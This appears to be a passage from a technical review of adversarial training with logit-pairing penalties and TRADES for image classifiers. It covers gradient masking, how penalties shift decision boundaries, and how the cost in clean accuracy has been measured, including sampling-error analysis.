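| Fully adversarial | Least likely class | 16.3 | 16.5 | 21.8 | 19.7 |

Adding ALP to half-adversarial training raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.7 points. With fully adversarial training, ALP made almost no difference under random targets and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points under the least likely target. When training used the least likely class, switching from half to fully adversarial training helped more than adding ALP. Under random targets, the switch raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%, while ALP raised it to 13.5%.

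These results support Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted training only for the half-adversarial networks, where untargeted attacks during training gave higher accuracy in all four comparisons. In fully adversarial training without ALP, untargeted attacks gave lower accuracy (12.5%) than attacks with random targets (16.3%). But the network trained on untargeted attacks classified only about a fifth of clean images correctly, so its training had probably gone badly.

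The gains are far smaller than the 24 points in the original ImageNet comparison. The datasets, architectures and starting weights differ, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Still, fully adversarial training was the stronger baseline in several settings, and ALP rarely improved on it.

Even the remaining gains could shrink under stronger attacks, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether ALP makes networks more robust or only distorts the loss surface in ways that their attack could not fully overcome. They released the trained networks on their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, for anyone who wants to develop an attack that can break them with less computation.

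### Unstable training runs with TRADES

TRADES has a better record under strong attacks, and its nine-point lead over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 held under AutoAttack. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that PGD, AutoAttack and a new guided attack give equivalent results against each of two defences, TRADES and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. It concludes that neither defence masks gradients.

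That conclusion doesn't apply to every network trained with TRADES. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li and colleagues found that PGD overstates the robustness of networks from some training runs, which they call unstable. A researcher who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best PGD score may therefore pick one from an unstable run, even if another network is more robust. A researcher can make the same mistake within a single run by using PGD on validation images to choose the final checkpoint.

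Instability was more common with a low β (the weight on the KL penalty), small batches or a high learning rate. It was also more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the number of classes matters.

This helps explain why their results differ from those of *Guidance Through Surrogate*. A study that tries many values of β may encounter unstable networks that a test of one standard TRADES model may miss. Comparisons across β are especially likely to mislead, because PGD may overstate the robustness of the networks with the weakest penalty and make them look like a good compromise between clean and robust accuracy.

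Li and colleagues attribute the overestimation to gradient masking. Part of their evidence is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a score for how much further an attack could raise the loss. If $\delta$ is the perturbation that PGD has found and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image, the score is:

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g$$

The first term is the largest value $\delta \cdot g$ could take within the limit, and the second is the value the attack achieved. For an image with two pixels, a limit of 1 and a gradient of (2, −1), the perturbation (1, −1) gives 3 − 3 = 0, so no small move within the limit would raise the loss. The perturbation (1, 1) gives 3 − 1 = 2, because the second pixel's perturbation should be −1. A high score after many steps means that PGD has not settled, often because the gradient keeps changing direction.

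A low FOSC score doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, such as at a small local peak or on a flat region of the loss. FOSC is most useful for catching unstable runs early, since it takes far less computation than a full AutoAttack test.

The TRADES loss allows this kind of masking because it trains the network only against the perturbations that its ten-step attack finds. As in the one-step training that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the network can lower its loss by making strong perturbations harder for the attack to find, without becoming robust. This is more difficult against ten steps than against one, which may be why the problem appears only in some runs.

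Some unstable runs recovered on their own later in training, which led Li and colleagues to propose adding Gaussian noise to the images whenever the FOSC score passes a threshold. They also suggest changing the settings that cause instability or retraining the network. Retraining works only if the researcher notices the problem, so the final test should include AutoAttack or another attack that differs from the one used in training.

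### Later tests

No independent study seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiments on unstable runs. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists five contradictions in the literature on robustness testing, including one about the safety of TRADES, which it attributes to gradient masking under particular training settings. It bases this on Li and colleagues' paper, so it adds no separate evidence about how often the problem occurs.

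Researchers still use TRADES. *SORA*, for example, sets β to 6 in all its experiments, the value Zhang and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) finds that TRADES performs better overall than ordinary adversarial training for robust fine-tuning of pre-trained networks. The advantage was largest for convolutional and hybrid networks, while the two methods did about equally well on attention-based ones.

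*MemLoss* (2025) tests a CIFAR-10 network that combines TRADES with recycled adversarial examples. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 200 lowered its accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.13%, and extra restarts also made little difference. This is reassuring, but Mosbach and colleagues' results show that step size matters too. An attack stuck at a local peak will stay there however many small steps it takes. *MemLoss* also uses AutoAttack, a better safeguard against the failure that Li and colleagues found.

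AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. Talluri cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets networks in which the gradient of one part of the attack's loss overwhelms the rest and steers the search in a poor direction. A pairing penalty's small advantage under AutoAttack may therefore shrink under an attack designed for that particular network.

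## Why might pairing move clean images of other classes toward a decision boundary?

A pairing penalty can lower a network's accuracy on clean images even when it makes the network more robust. When Na and colleagues added the pivot loss to ensemble and cascade training, clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point, but it did not fall when they added the loss to one-step training. They suggest that the penalty might move clean images of other classes toward a decision boundary, even though those images are not in the pair it compares.

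Ensemble and cascade training use more varied perturbations than one-step training. Na and colleagues think these perturbations more often leave an adversarial embedding close to a decision boundary. The pivot loss then pulls the region around that embedding toward the clean embedding. They suggest that clean embeddings from other classes "might also be moved toward the decision boundary" as a result.

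Suppose an attack alters a picture of a cat until its embedding lies close to those of dogs. The pivot loss changes the network's weights to move this embedding back toward those of cats. A clean picture of a cat-like dog may have an embedding close to the altered picture's, so the same weight change may also move the dog's embedding toward those of cats. If it crosses the decision boundary, the network misclassifies a clean image that it used to classify correctly.

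This explanation is a conjecture. Na and colleagues did not count how many adversarial embeddings lay near a boundary under each kind of training, or measure how far the clean embeddings of other classes moved. Their plot of average logits on CIFAR-10 comes from 20-layer networks and averages all the wrong classes together, so it can't show whether dogs, for example, moved toward cats. The loss of clean accuracy did appear only with the more varied attacks, as the conjecture implies, but this doesn't test the conjecture because they proposed it to explain that pattern.

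### How an update for one image moves another

The stop-gradient in the pivot loss blocks the gradient through the clean half of the pair, but it can't keep the embeddings of other images fixed. The network computes every embedding with the same weights, so changing them for one pair changes the embeddings of all images, including those outside the batch.

A linear encoder with a single feature, $E(x) = w \cdot x$, makes the effect easy to calculate. The pivot loss is $(E_{adv} - E_{clean})^2$ with $E_{clean}$ held constant, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is $2(E_{adv} - E_{clean})\,x_{adv}$. After a step of size η, the new weights are:

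$$w_{new} = w - 2\eta\,(E_{adv} - E_{clean})\,x_{adv}$$

Taking the dot product with another image $x_B$ gives the change in that image's embedding:

$$\Delta E_B = -2\eta\,(E_{adv} - E_{clean})\,(x_{adv} \cdot x_B)$$

Image B's embedding does not move only if the paired embeddings already match or the dot product of B and the adversarial image is zero. In a deep network, derivative matrices replace the images. If $J_B$ and $J'$ are the derivatives of B's embedding and the adversarial embedding with respect to the weights, B's embedding moves by approximately $-2\eta J_B J'^\top(h' - h)$.

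The same reasoning applies to losses. *Stiffness* (2019) shows that a small gradient step on one example changes the loss on another by $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, a step that lowers the loss on one image raises it on the other.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. The boundary lies at $E = 0$, with class A on the positive side and class B on the negative side. The weights are (1, 1) and the step size is 0.1. A clean image of class A is (1, 0), and an attack on its second feature changes it to (1, −0.8). A clean image of class B is (0, −1).

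The embeddings are 1 for clean A, 0.2 for adversarial A and −1 for clean B. The attack has therefore left A's copy close to the boundary, as in the conjecture. The pair differs by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the dot product of adversarial A and clean B is 0.8, so the pivot loss changes B's embedding by:

$$-2 \times 0.1 \times (-0.8) \times 0.8 = 0.128$$

The step changes the weights to (1.16, 0.872). The attack alters the second feature, so the penalty makes the network rely on that feature less. But it is also the only evidence that B belongs to its class, so B moves from −1 to −0.872, closer to the boundary.

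The bidirectional loss moves B by the same amount. Its gradient contains $x_{adv} - x_{clean}$ instead of $x_{adv}$. That difference is (0, −0.8) here, so the new weights are (1, 0.872). The two losses change the first weight differently, but this doesn't affect B because its first feature is zero.

The results differ if B shares features with clean A. For an image of class B at (0.5, −1), the pivot loss causes a shift of 0.208 toward the boundary and the bidirectional loss a shift of 0.128. For one at (−0.5, −1), the pivot loss causes a shift of 0.048 and the bidirectional loss again 0.128. A stop-gradient can therefore make the shift larger or smaller, depending on the images.

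In these examples B stays on the correct side of the boundary, so accuracy doesn't change. An image of class B that starts closer to the boundary is more likely to cross it. For example, an image at (0.9, −1) has embedding −0.1, and one step moves it to 0.172 with the pivot loss or 0.028 with the bidirectional loss, so the network misclassifies it in both cases.

Cross-entropy on adversarial images can also have this side effect. Suppose $E$ is also the difference between the logits of the two classes. With the same step size, cross-entropy on adversarial A moves clean B 0.036 toward the boundary, while cross-entropy on clean B moves it back 0.027. Adversarial training can therefore cause some drift without pairing, so a test of the conjecture has to measure how much the penalty adds.

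### Distinguishing drift from shrinkage and overlap

Shrinking both weights by the same factor also brings B's embedding closer to zero. The table compares the two penalties with multiplying both weights by 0.872. The last row gives the smallest change that would take clean B to the boundary if both features can change by that amount at once. For a linear encoder without a bias, this is $|E_B|$ divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

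| | Before | Pivot loss | Bidirectional loss | Uniform shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1) | (1.16, 0.872) | (1, 0.872) | (0.872, 0.872) |
| Embedding of clean A | 1 | 1.16 | 1 | 0.872 |
| Embedding of adversarial A | 0.2 | 0.462 | 0.302 | 0.174 |
| Distance between the pair | 0.8 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Embedding of clean B | −1 | −0.872 | −0.872 | −0.872 |
| Distance from clean B to the boundary, in input space | 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.5 |

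All three changes reduce the distance between the pair by the same amount and leave B with the same embedding. But shrinkage leaves B as far from the boundary in input space as before, while the two penalties reduce B's distance from the boundary and increase clean A's by the same amount. Someone looking at a plot of raw embeddings could therefore mistake shrinkage for drift.

Na and colleagues describe a separate problem at high penalty weights, where all the classes crowd together and overlap. The conjecture concerns networks trained with a weight 3,000 times smaller than the one above which training diverged. At this low weight, the drop in clean accuracy depended on which adversarial examples the network was trained on, so the weight alone can't explain it.

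The two explanations may still be hard to separate in practice. Stronger adversarial examples usually have embeddings further from the clean ones, which makes the penalty larger even at the same weight. Ensemble and cascade training could therefore increase both general crowding and any drift near particular boundaries.

### Which classes attacks push together

The conjecture requires adversarial copies to end up near images of other classes. Even untargeted attacks tend to push images toward particular classes. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of untargeted PGD. The network classified almost half of the attacked dog images as cats, and over 40% of the attacked cat images as dogs.

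The gradient of cross-entropy explains this bias. For an embedding $h$ with correct class $y$, it is:

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

The pull toward each wrong class is weighted by that class's predicted probability. For the clean cat image used earlier, the pull toward dog has almost three times the weight of the pull toward frog. As an attack raises the probability of dog, dog's share of the gradient grows. Hou and colleagues omit the $w_y$ term from their version of this formula, which makes it inexact but doesn't change the relative weights of the wrong classes.

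*MadNet* (2019) links the mistakes that a Carlini–Wagner attack causes on CIFAR-10 to the distances between the classes' average embeddings. The attack could most easily confuse classes with nearby clusters, so trucks were often misclassified as cars and dogs as cats. The distances only partly predicted which wrong class an attack would reach, though.

Similar classes should also be most exposed to drift. The linear example overstates how far an update spreads, since a linear encoder can respond strongly even to a dissimilar image. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a step on one image had a large effect on a distant image in a linear classifier, but a relatively small effect in a nonlinear one. The paper calls this property of the nonlinear classifier local elasticity. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) says that the effect in well-trained networks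 depends on how similar the two images are in meaning.

The conjecture is therefore more plausible for some classes than for others. Pulling the embedding of a cat's adversarial copy back toward the clean cat's may well move the embeddings of clean dogs, but should affect those of clean ships much less. Local elasticity doesn't determine whether a given dog's embedding moves in the harmful direction, though it would if it responded to the weights in nearly the same way as the copy's.

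### Uneven losses between classes

Adversarial training harms some classes more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) measured this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images that a network trained with PGD misclassified.

| | Clean images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 32.8 | 82.4 |
| Car | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| All classes | 15.5 | 56.4 |

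Switching from ordinary to adversarial training raised clean error much more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships. *GF-Score* (2026), a framework for comparing robustness between classes, credits Benz and colleagues (2021) with the first evidence of this unevenness. They found gaps of more than 30 percentage points in robust accuracy between classes. By 2025, Jin and colleagues were training networks with a penalty on the confusion matrix under attack, which records how often attacked images of each class are classified as each other class.

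Changes to training that help one class can also harm another. *DAFA* (2024) provides evidence of this in its study of methods that try to even out robustness across classes in networks trained with TRADES. It reports that these methods help cats, the weakest class, by restricting what the network learns about other classes.

None of this isolates the effect of pairing. The network that produced the table's results had no pairing penalty, and cats and dogs look alike, so almost any constraint on the network might reduce accuracy on them first. Still, if pairing causes the drift that Na and colleagues suggest, the additional errors should fall mainly on classes that attacks already confuse.

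### How the boundary moves during training

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how individual training steps move the boundary relative to each image. They define an image's margin as its distance in pixel space from the nearest point on the boundary. The speed of the boundary is the rate at which this margin grows. Let $\varphi$ be the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, $\hat{x}$ the nearest boundary point and $\dot\theta$ the rate at which training changes the weights. For the L∞ distance, the speed is:

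$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta \varphi(\hat{x}) \cdot \dot\theta}{\|\nabla_x \varphi(\hat{x})\|_1}$$

The numerator measures how quickly the update makes the model favor the correct class at the boundary point. The denominator converts this rate into a speed in pixel space, because a given change in the logits moves the boundary further where the logits vary slowly with the pixels. A negative speed means the image is becoming easier to attack.

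They applied one step of adversarial training to two partly trained 18-layer networks, one trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, with no robustness, and one with 42% robust accuracy after some adversarial training. The decision boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network, and 29.4% in the second. These images were in the training batch, so the update reduced the margins of some of the examples it was meant to make more robust.

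The measurements are fairly careful. Xu and colleagues used 100 iterations of FAB to locate the nearest boundary point, and excluded the roughly 15% of correctly classified images for which this didn't work well. They also replaced batch normalisation, because it makes a network's boundary differ between training and testing. Over a whole training run, the share of vulnerable images losing margin fell but never reached zero.

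This confirms that an adversarial update can help some images while pushing others toward the boundary. But the loss was plain cross-entropy, and the analysis doesn't break the results down by class or separate the effect of an image's own adversarial copy from that of other images. The share also depends on the training objective. A loss that prioritizes the smallest margins reduced it from 29.2% to 15.3% among the most vulnerable images in the first network. A pairing penalty could raise or lower it.

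*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that ordinary training brings the boundary steadily closer to most images, while adversarial training largely prevents this. Under both, though, misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance shrank further as training went on. The average distance can therefore fail to show what happens to difficult images, which matter most for small changes in accuracy.

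### When extra margin costs accuracy

Moving the boundary away from one class can give that class a larger margin than it needs and leave less room for another. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes part of the loss in clean accuracy to this excess margin. Adversarial training usually applies one perturbation limit to every image. As the limit grows, more perturbed copies of images near the boundary cross it and land among clean images of another class, which the paper calls a cross-over mixture problem. This resembles the starting point of the conjecture, because pulling those copies back changes the network in a region that other clean images occupy.

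*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) gives an example even closer to the worked illustration. Two classes form noisy circles in three dimensions, and only the third dimension separates them. A small network with standard adversarial training became robust by making the margin in the third dimension infinite, so that moving along it never reached the boundary. The network had in effect stopped using the only feature that separates the classes, and it lost clean accuracy. A modified method avoids training on perturbations that point too directly away from the data. It kept the margin finite and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

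Wang and colleagues found a related effect on real images. They define a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can cause it to misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit, or 0.8/255. Weakening the perturbations on these images improved clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, while weakening them on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. They argue that full perturbations near the boundary make it more complex without helping the network generalize to new images.

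These results support the idea that adversarial copies near a boundary can reduce clean accuracy. In each case, though, the drop came from adversarial training without a pairing penalty. Adding the penalty might reduce accuracy further by pulling on the same copies again, or it might only repeat what cross-entropy already does.

Training on examples near the boundary can also help. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) attacked each image, saved the first altered version that the network misclassified, and added it to training with its correct label. They combined this with a method that discourages overconfident predictions by comparing them with an average of earlier ones. Adding the examples raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.11% to 83.99%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 50%.

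So having adversarial examples near a boundary doesn't by itself reduce clean accuracy. If the conjecture is right, the harm must depend on how the loss uses them. The comparison is loose, though, because Hameed and Buesser's baseline trained only on full-strength adversarial examples. Weaker ones may have helped mainly because they were more like clean images, which Na and colleagues' networks already had in every batch.

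### A parallel in training without labels

The most relevant measurements of different images moving closer together come from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels by pulling two altered versions of one image together and pushing different images apart. Adversarial contrastive learning adds an adversarial copy to the versions it pulls together. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, argue that this causes "identity confusion". The attack moves the copy toward some other image, so pulling the original toward its copy also pulls it toward that other image.

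They tested this by changing how the pull is divided within each pair. A coefficient α sets the clean image's share of the movement. At α = 0 only the adversarial embedding moves, and at 0.5 both move equally. When only the clean embedding moved (α = 1), every image collapsed to the same point. The encoder normalises all embeddings to the same length, so ordinary shrinkage can't explain the collapse.

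Yu and colleagues also plotted the distances between different images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that reducing the clean image's share of the pull generally made these distances larger. Na and colleagues made no equivalent measurement for the pivot loss.

The parallel is seriously limited because the conjecture about the pivot loss concerns an indirect effect on images outside the pair. Identity confusion acts directly on the clean image in the pair, and a stop-gradient removes that pull. The contrastive experiments also have no labels to hold the classes apart, and their distances include pairs of different images from the same class, which don't need to be far apart. The experiments show that pairing can bring different images together, but this is easier there than in a supervised classifier.

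### What would test the conjecture

A direct test would compare per-class margins in networks trained with and without the pairing penalty. The two networks in each comparison should share a random seed, so that they have the same initial weights, image order, crops and flips. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show how much the margins vary by chance. Cascade training suits this test because its iterative adversarial examples come from a fixed network, so both networks can train on the same ones.

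Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a loss of one percentage point is 100 images. If they were all dogs, accuracy on dogs would fall by ten points, but if they were spread evenly, each class would lose only one. Margins can reveal a change before any image crosses the boundary. For a clean dog with embedding $h$, the distance to the boundary between dog and cat in embedding space is:

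$$m = \frac{(w_{dog} - w_{cat}) \cdot h + b_{dog} - b_{cat}}{\|w_{dog} - w_{cat}\|}$$

Dividing $m$ by the distance between the average dog and cat embeddings removes most of the effect of uniform shrinkage. Measuring margins in pixel space would provide a second check.

If the conjecture is right, dog images should lose margin mainly against the classes whose adversarial copies land near them, and the loss should be larger with cascade or ensemble examples than with one-step examples. General overlap would instead reduce the margins of most classes, and it should grow with the penalty weight. Because a stronger attack also increases the penalty, the experiment should record the distance between paired embeddings to separate these effects.

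The speed formula of Xu and colleagues offers a shorter test. The speed is linear in the weight update, so under plain gradient descent it splits exactly into contributions from cross-entropy and from the pairing penalty. In the worked illustration, the penalty contributes −0.72 to B's speed under the pivot loss and −0.32 under the bidirectional loss. The same calculation on clean images outside the batch would show whether the penalty itself moves the boundary toward them, but only at one moment in training, and a later update could reverse the effect.

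Adding a term that pushes classes apart would be a less informative test. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together, including adversarial ones, and pushes other classes away. A plain pairing penalty doesn't push classes apart. If adding that push restored clean accuracy, it would still be unclear why accuracy had fallen, because pushing classes apart can increase margins regardless of what had reduced them.

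A more specific intervention would leave cat images out of the pairing penalty but keep them in the classification loss. If pulling back the adversarial copies of cat images had been moving dog images toward the boundary, clean dog images should regain margin against the cat class, and ship images should barely change. If the dog images did not regain margin, the explanation Na and colleagues propose would be unlikely for that pair of classes.

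## How much clean accuracy does pairing cost, and how has this been measured?

In published comparisons, adding a pairing penalty has lowered a network's clean accuracy by 0 to 17 percentage points. All but two of the losses are below 5 points, and many are too small to distinguish from chance. The papers report a single figure for each setting, with no repeated training runs, and some of the figures are based on only 1,000 test images.

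### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison uses two networks whose training differs only in the penalty. The table lists sixteen such comparisons. Those from Na and colleagues test the pivot loss, and those from Kannan and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues test ALP. Accuracy is the percentage of clean test images that a network classified correctly. The last column gives the standard error of the change in accuracy, or how much the change would typically vary with a different random sample of test images.

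| Source | Dataset | Training | Without pairing | With pairing | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | MNIST | One-step | 99.6 | 99.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| | CIFAR-10 | One-step | 92.3 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 92.3 | 91.3 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Cascade | 92.3 | 91.5 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Kannan and colleagues | MNIST | Half-adversarial | 98.5 or 98.8 | 98.8 | +0.3 or 0.0 | 0.2 |
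| | SVHN | Half-adversarial | 96.9 | 96.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | MNIST | Clean images only | 99.2 | 98.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| | MNIST | Half-adversarial | 99.1 | 98.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| | MNIST | Fully adversarial | 98.9 | 98.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Clean images only | 83.0 | 71.5 | −11.5 | 1.9 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Half-adversarial | 73.8 | 70.4 | −3.4 | 2.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Fully adversarial | 65.7 | 65.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
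| | Tiny ImageNet | Clean images only | 53.0 | 53.3 | +0.3 | 2.2 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | Half-adversarial, untargeted | 54.7 | 37.4 | −17.3 | 2.2 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | Half-adversarial, least likely target | 46.3 | 45.2 | −1.1 | 2.2 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | Fully adversarial, least likely target | 41.2 | 37.0 | −4.2 | 2.2 |

Clean accuracy fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. One of the two apparent gains, on MNIST, depends on which baseline is correct. Kannan and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 98.5% for adversarial training when they compare it with ALP, but 98.8% when they compare it with logit squeezing, although the accuracies under attack are the same in both comparisons. If the higher figure is correct, ALP made no difference to clean accuracy. The other gain, on Tiny ImageNet, is about 0.3 percentage points.

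In the rows marked "clean images only", the classification loss leaves out adversarial images, so the network without pairing is undefended and the change in clean accuracy is the effect of the whole defence. On CIFAR-10, ALP lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points. Compared with the same undefended network, half-adversarial training without pairing lowered it by 9.2 points and fully adversarial training by 17.3.

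Pairing can also lower clean accuracy without adding robustness. Mosbach and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with clean logit pairing, which pairs random clean images. It scored 73.9% on clean images, 9.1 points below the undefended network, and their strongest attack defeated it on every image. Logit squeezing reduced clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. Both networks were trained with the same amount of Gaussian noise, so the noise probably explains little of the larger drop. On SVHN, Kannan and colleagues' network with clean logit pairing scored 95.5%, 0.7 points below ALP.

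### Figures without a matched baseline

Kannan and colleagues report a "slight dip" in clean accuracy on ImageNet, to 72%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists an ALP model for ImageNet at 49.0%. The two figures are probably for different models. Neither paper gives the accuracy of the same network without ALP, so neither figure measures the cost of pairing.

An unmatched baseline can make a loss in clean accuracy look like a gain. The ALP model that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet had 72.0% clean accuracy when Mosbach and colleagues tested it, 19 points higher than their own undefended network. But the released model had been pretrained on the full ImageNet, while Mosbach and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

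*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones and shows that the measured loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, but only 7.6 points below undefended models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 29.5 and 17.5 points. The undefended accuracies come from published papers and model collections, so the training methods also differ. These averages therefore can't isolate the effect of a single penalty, but they suggest that adversarial training itself usually lowers clean accuracy by far more than the one point that Na and colleagues lost by adding the pivot loss.

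### Sampling error

If a network's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ random images has a standard error of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 0.27 percentage points for an accuracy of 92.3% on 10,000 images, and about 1.6 points for 50% on 1,000 images. If two networks make their mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table uses this formula, on the assumption that Kannan and colleagues tested on all 26,032 SVHN test images.

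A difference of more than two standard errors would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The two largest losses, at six and almost eight standard errors, are clearly more than sampling error, as is the SVHN loss, at more than four. Na and colleagues' losses are closer to the threshold, at 2.6 standard errors for ensemble training and 2.1 for cascade training. Even if pairing had no effect, roughly one of the sixteen comparisons would cross the threshold by chance.

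A measured change of zero is as uncertain as any other. Mosbach and colleagues' two fully adversarial CIFAR-10 networks both scored 65.7%, but the true change could still be a gain or loss of about 4 points.

### Testing both networks on the same images

The independent calculation usually overstates the uncertainty, because researchers tend to test both networks on the same images. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the network without pairing classifies correctly, and $c$ the number that only the network with pairing does. The loss of accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is:

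$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In Na and colleagues' ensemble comparison, $b - c$ is about 100. The standard error is 0.28 points if $b$ is 450 and $c$ is 350, but 0.14 points if they are 150 and 50. Both pairs give the same one-point loss, so the two accuracies alone aren't enough to calculate the standard error.

None of the three papers reports $b$ and $c$, but research on repeated training offers a rough guide. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites evidence that two networks trained in the same way disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong. For Na and colleagues' networks, that would be about 800 images, and the losses in clean accuracy with ensemble and cascade training would be 3.5 and 2.8 standard errors. These figures could be too high, since a network trained with a penalty and one trained without it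 may disagree on more images than two trained in the same way.

Mosbach and colleagues' code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, shows that their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests always use the same randomly chosen images. If the half-adversarial CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on 28% of these images, the 3.4-point difference between them would be about two standard errors, up from 1.7.

Their Tiny ImageNet tests also take the images in a fixed order, but it's unclear whether the clean accuracies come from 1,000 images, as in one script, or all 10,000, as in another. If the two networks' mistakes were independent, the 4.2-point loss with fully adversarial training would be 1.9 standard errors with 1,000 images and about six with 10,000. The paired calculation would probably raise both figures.

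Mosbach and colleagues report two clean accuracies, 53.5% and 51.5%, for one Tiny ImageNet network trained with ALP on least likely targets but without adversarial cross-entropy. That gap could arise because one test used 1,000 images and the other 10,000. But the accuracies under the default attack also differ, at 17.2% and 12.2%, which is about three standard errors even for independent samples. The figures may therefore come from two different networks, so the table above omits them.

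### Repeating the training

Testing on more images makes the comparison of two particular networks more precise. But researchers usually want to compare training methods, and retraining with another random seed produces a different network.

Jordan measured this variation across 60,000 networks given ordinary training on CIFAR-10. After 64 epochs, or passes through the training data, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best network was 1.4 points better than the worst. Picard found a similar spread across 500 seeds in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), where accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points, the difference between two random runs has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so a one-point loss would be unlikely to come from the seed alone.

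Most of the variation that Jordan found was specific to the test set. When he divided the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The variation comes from images that a network gets right in some runs and wrong in others. If these outcomes are independent and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, the variance of the accuracy is:

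$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. The same unstable images contribute to $b$ and $c$ in the paired calculation, so adding the variation between seeds to the paired standard error would count much of that variation twice.

The prediction fails when training is too short. After four epochs, the predicted standard deviation is 0.22 points, but the measured one was 0.56, because some networks really were better than others. Adversarial training could also cause this extra variation, which a test of two single networks can't detect.

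The few published reruns of adversarial training suggest that clean accuracy usually varies little between runs. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points over three CIFAR-10 runs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 0.18 points over five runs of another method. But three runs give only a rough estimate. If accuracies are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.1 points is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.6. Neither paper includes reruns of the pivot loss or ALP.

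If Na and colleagues' networks varied no more than these, the drops in clean accuracy they measured with ensemble and cascade training are probably real. However, starting every configuration from the same briefly trained network may not have made their runs much more comparable. Jordan replicated a finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights can cause as much disagreement between two networks as changing all the random choices, although the effect depended on how long the networks were trained.

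An occasional failed run is a bigger problem than ordinary variation. Mosbach and colleagues' fully adversarial Tiny ImageNet network scored only 19.6% on clean images after training on untargeted attacks, even without pairing. The 17.3-point loss from pairing also occurred with untargeted attacks, compared with a 1.1-point loss with least likely targets. Sampling error can't explain the larger loss, but one bad training run could. Repeating each setting five times would probably show whether it did.

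### Varying the penalty weight

Comparing a single pair of networks measures the cost at only one penalty weight. Na and colleagues trained 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks with different weights on the pivot loss. Clean accuracy fell as the weight rose, and training diverged at weights above 0.3.

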